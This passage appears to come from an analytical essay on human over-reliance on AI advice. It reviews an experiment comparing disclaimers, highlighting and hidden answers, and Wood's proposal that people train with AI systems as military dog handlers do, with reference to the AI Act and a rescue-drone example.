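The table shows how often people followed advice that differed from their first answer. Advice was helpful if following it would have improved that answer. For the jars, any move towards the model's estimate counts as following the advice.

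| | Logic, helpful advice | Logic, unhelpful advice | Jars, helpful advice | Jars, unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, highlighting and hidden answers clearly reduced over-reliance. People also seemed to follow less of the helpful advice, though those drops could be due to chance. With the jars, hidden answers clearly reduced both over-reliance and how much people followed helpful advice. None of the three versions significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

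The disclaimer looks best because, on the logic questions, it led people to follow helpful advice more often and unhelpful advice less often. Bo and colleagues report that it significantly improved the ratio between the two (p = 0.04). But this was the only significant result in 12 tests of that ratio, which covered three versions of the advice and four ways of scoring, and chance alone could easily produce one. Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, and the researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. A volunteer who hears the same reminder after every recommendation would probably learn to ignore it.

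The value of cognitive forcing depends on how good the advice is. On the logic questions, hiding the answer made people 8 percentage points less likely to follow helpful advice and 19 points less likely to follow unhelpful advice. If those effects held elsewhere, hiding the answer would prevent more bad choices than it caused only when the advice was helpful in fewer than about 70% of disagreements. For highlighting, the threshold is about 56%. An organisation with a better adviser might still accept the extra bad choices if following bad advice could kill someone and ignoring good advice would only waste time.

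Highlighting and hidden answers also made people spend longer on the advice. In the jar task, hiding the answer nearly doubled this time, measured relative to how long people had spent on their first answer. People rated all three versions as less helpful than ordinary advice, and those who saw highlighting also thought the advice was less accurate. If an organisation hides its robot's conclusions, staff may stop consulting the robot.

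Everyone in this experiment had to decide before seeing the advice, which Bo and colleagues acknowledge is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Even so, people who saw ordinary advice followed 56% of the unhelpful advice on the logic questions, and participants in the simulated drone strikes often deferred to the advice too. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell how much worse people would have done without deciding first.

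Deciding first also gives an organisation a record of what the person thought before the advice. Without that record, a supervisor cannot tell whether a volunteer agreed with the drone or just gave in to it. The volunteer could say "ridge" into her headset before the drone speaks, which would take a few seconds. This would be harder if the drone interrupted her with something urgent.

### Training with one system, as a dog handler does

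While these procedures change how a person receives each piece of advice, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes changing the person's whole relationship with the system. Wood argues that people who work with autonomous AI systems they cannot fully understand should see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with military dogs. A handler can't know what a dog is thinking, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks this familiarity matters more for trust than an explanation of how the system works.

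Under his proposal, the handler starts working with the system while it is still in training. She sees the data it learns from and the mistakes it makes, and tries to trick or break it. In the field, she decides whether conditions are safe enough to use it and is responsible for the results. Afterwards, she helps technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining. A rescue service could similarly have volunteers fly the drone over sun-warmed rocks before they need it to find a hiker.

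Wood writes mainly about armed forces, which the AI Act does not cover, but the training he proposes would fit the Act's requirement that overseers be competent and understand a system's limits. It would also give people the feedback that the students in Jones and colleagues' study needed before they became wary of a bad adviser. However, Wood has not tested the training in an experiment, and he says policymakers and military professionals will need to work out the details.

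Wood also lists ways AI differs from dogs. Many machines can share the same software, so one fault can affect all of them at once. A dog may err out of fear, whereas an AI system may err because of a programming mistake or an enemy's tampering with its training data. Handlers may also grow too attached to their machines. He cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

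Familiarity might also raise trust more than it improves judgement. Wood says that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what their animals will do. A handler whose trust grew more than her judgement would over-rely on her system. Researchers could test this by asking trained handlers and newcomers to predict which of a robot's recommendations are wrong.

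A handler's instinct is harder to develop with a language model than with a dog, because the model's wording may reveal less than the dog's posture does. Wood's handlers would at least know to be careful in new surroundings, which are easier to notice than a new kind of question.

The handler's experience may also become outdated, because a provider can replace a language model with a new version overnight. Suppose a handler has seen the drone get 40 of 50 recommendations right, and an update then reduces its accuracy from 80% to 60%. If she judges it by its whole record, she will need about 50 more recommendations before her estimate falls to 70%. Her long experience would make her slower than a newcomer to notice the change. If the update improved the drone, the same experience could lead her to reject good advice.

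This objection is weaker if the update changes only part of the system. A new language model might describe the planner's recommendations differently while the planner stays the same, so the volunteer's knowledge of warm rocks would still be useful. The rescue service could also keep the old version until handlers had tried the new one on recorded searches with known outcomes.

The AI Act does not guarantee them that chance. It defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. An update could make the drone worse at telling rocks from people without meeting that definition, particularly if the provider had planned for it in the original assessment. So a rescue service that relies on trained handlers would need its contract to require notice of every update and time to retrain before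 the new version is used.
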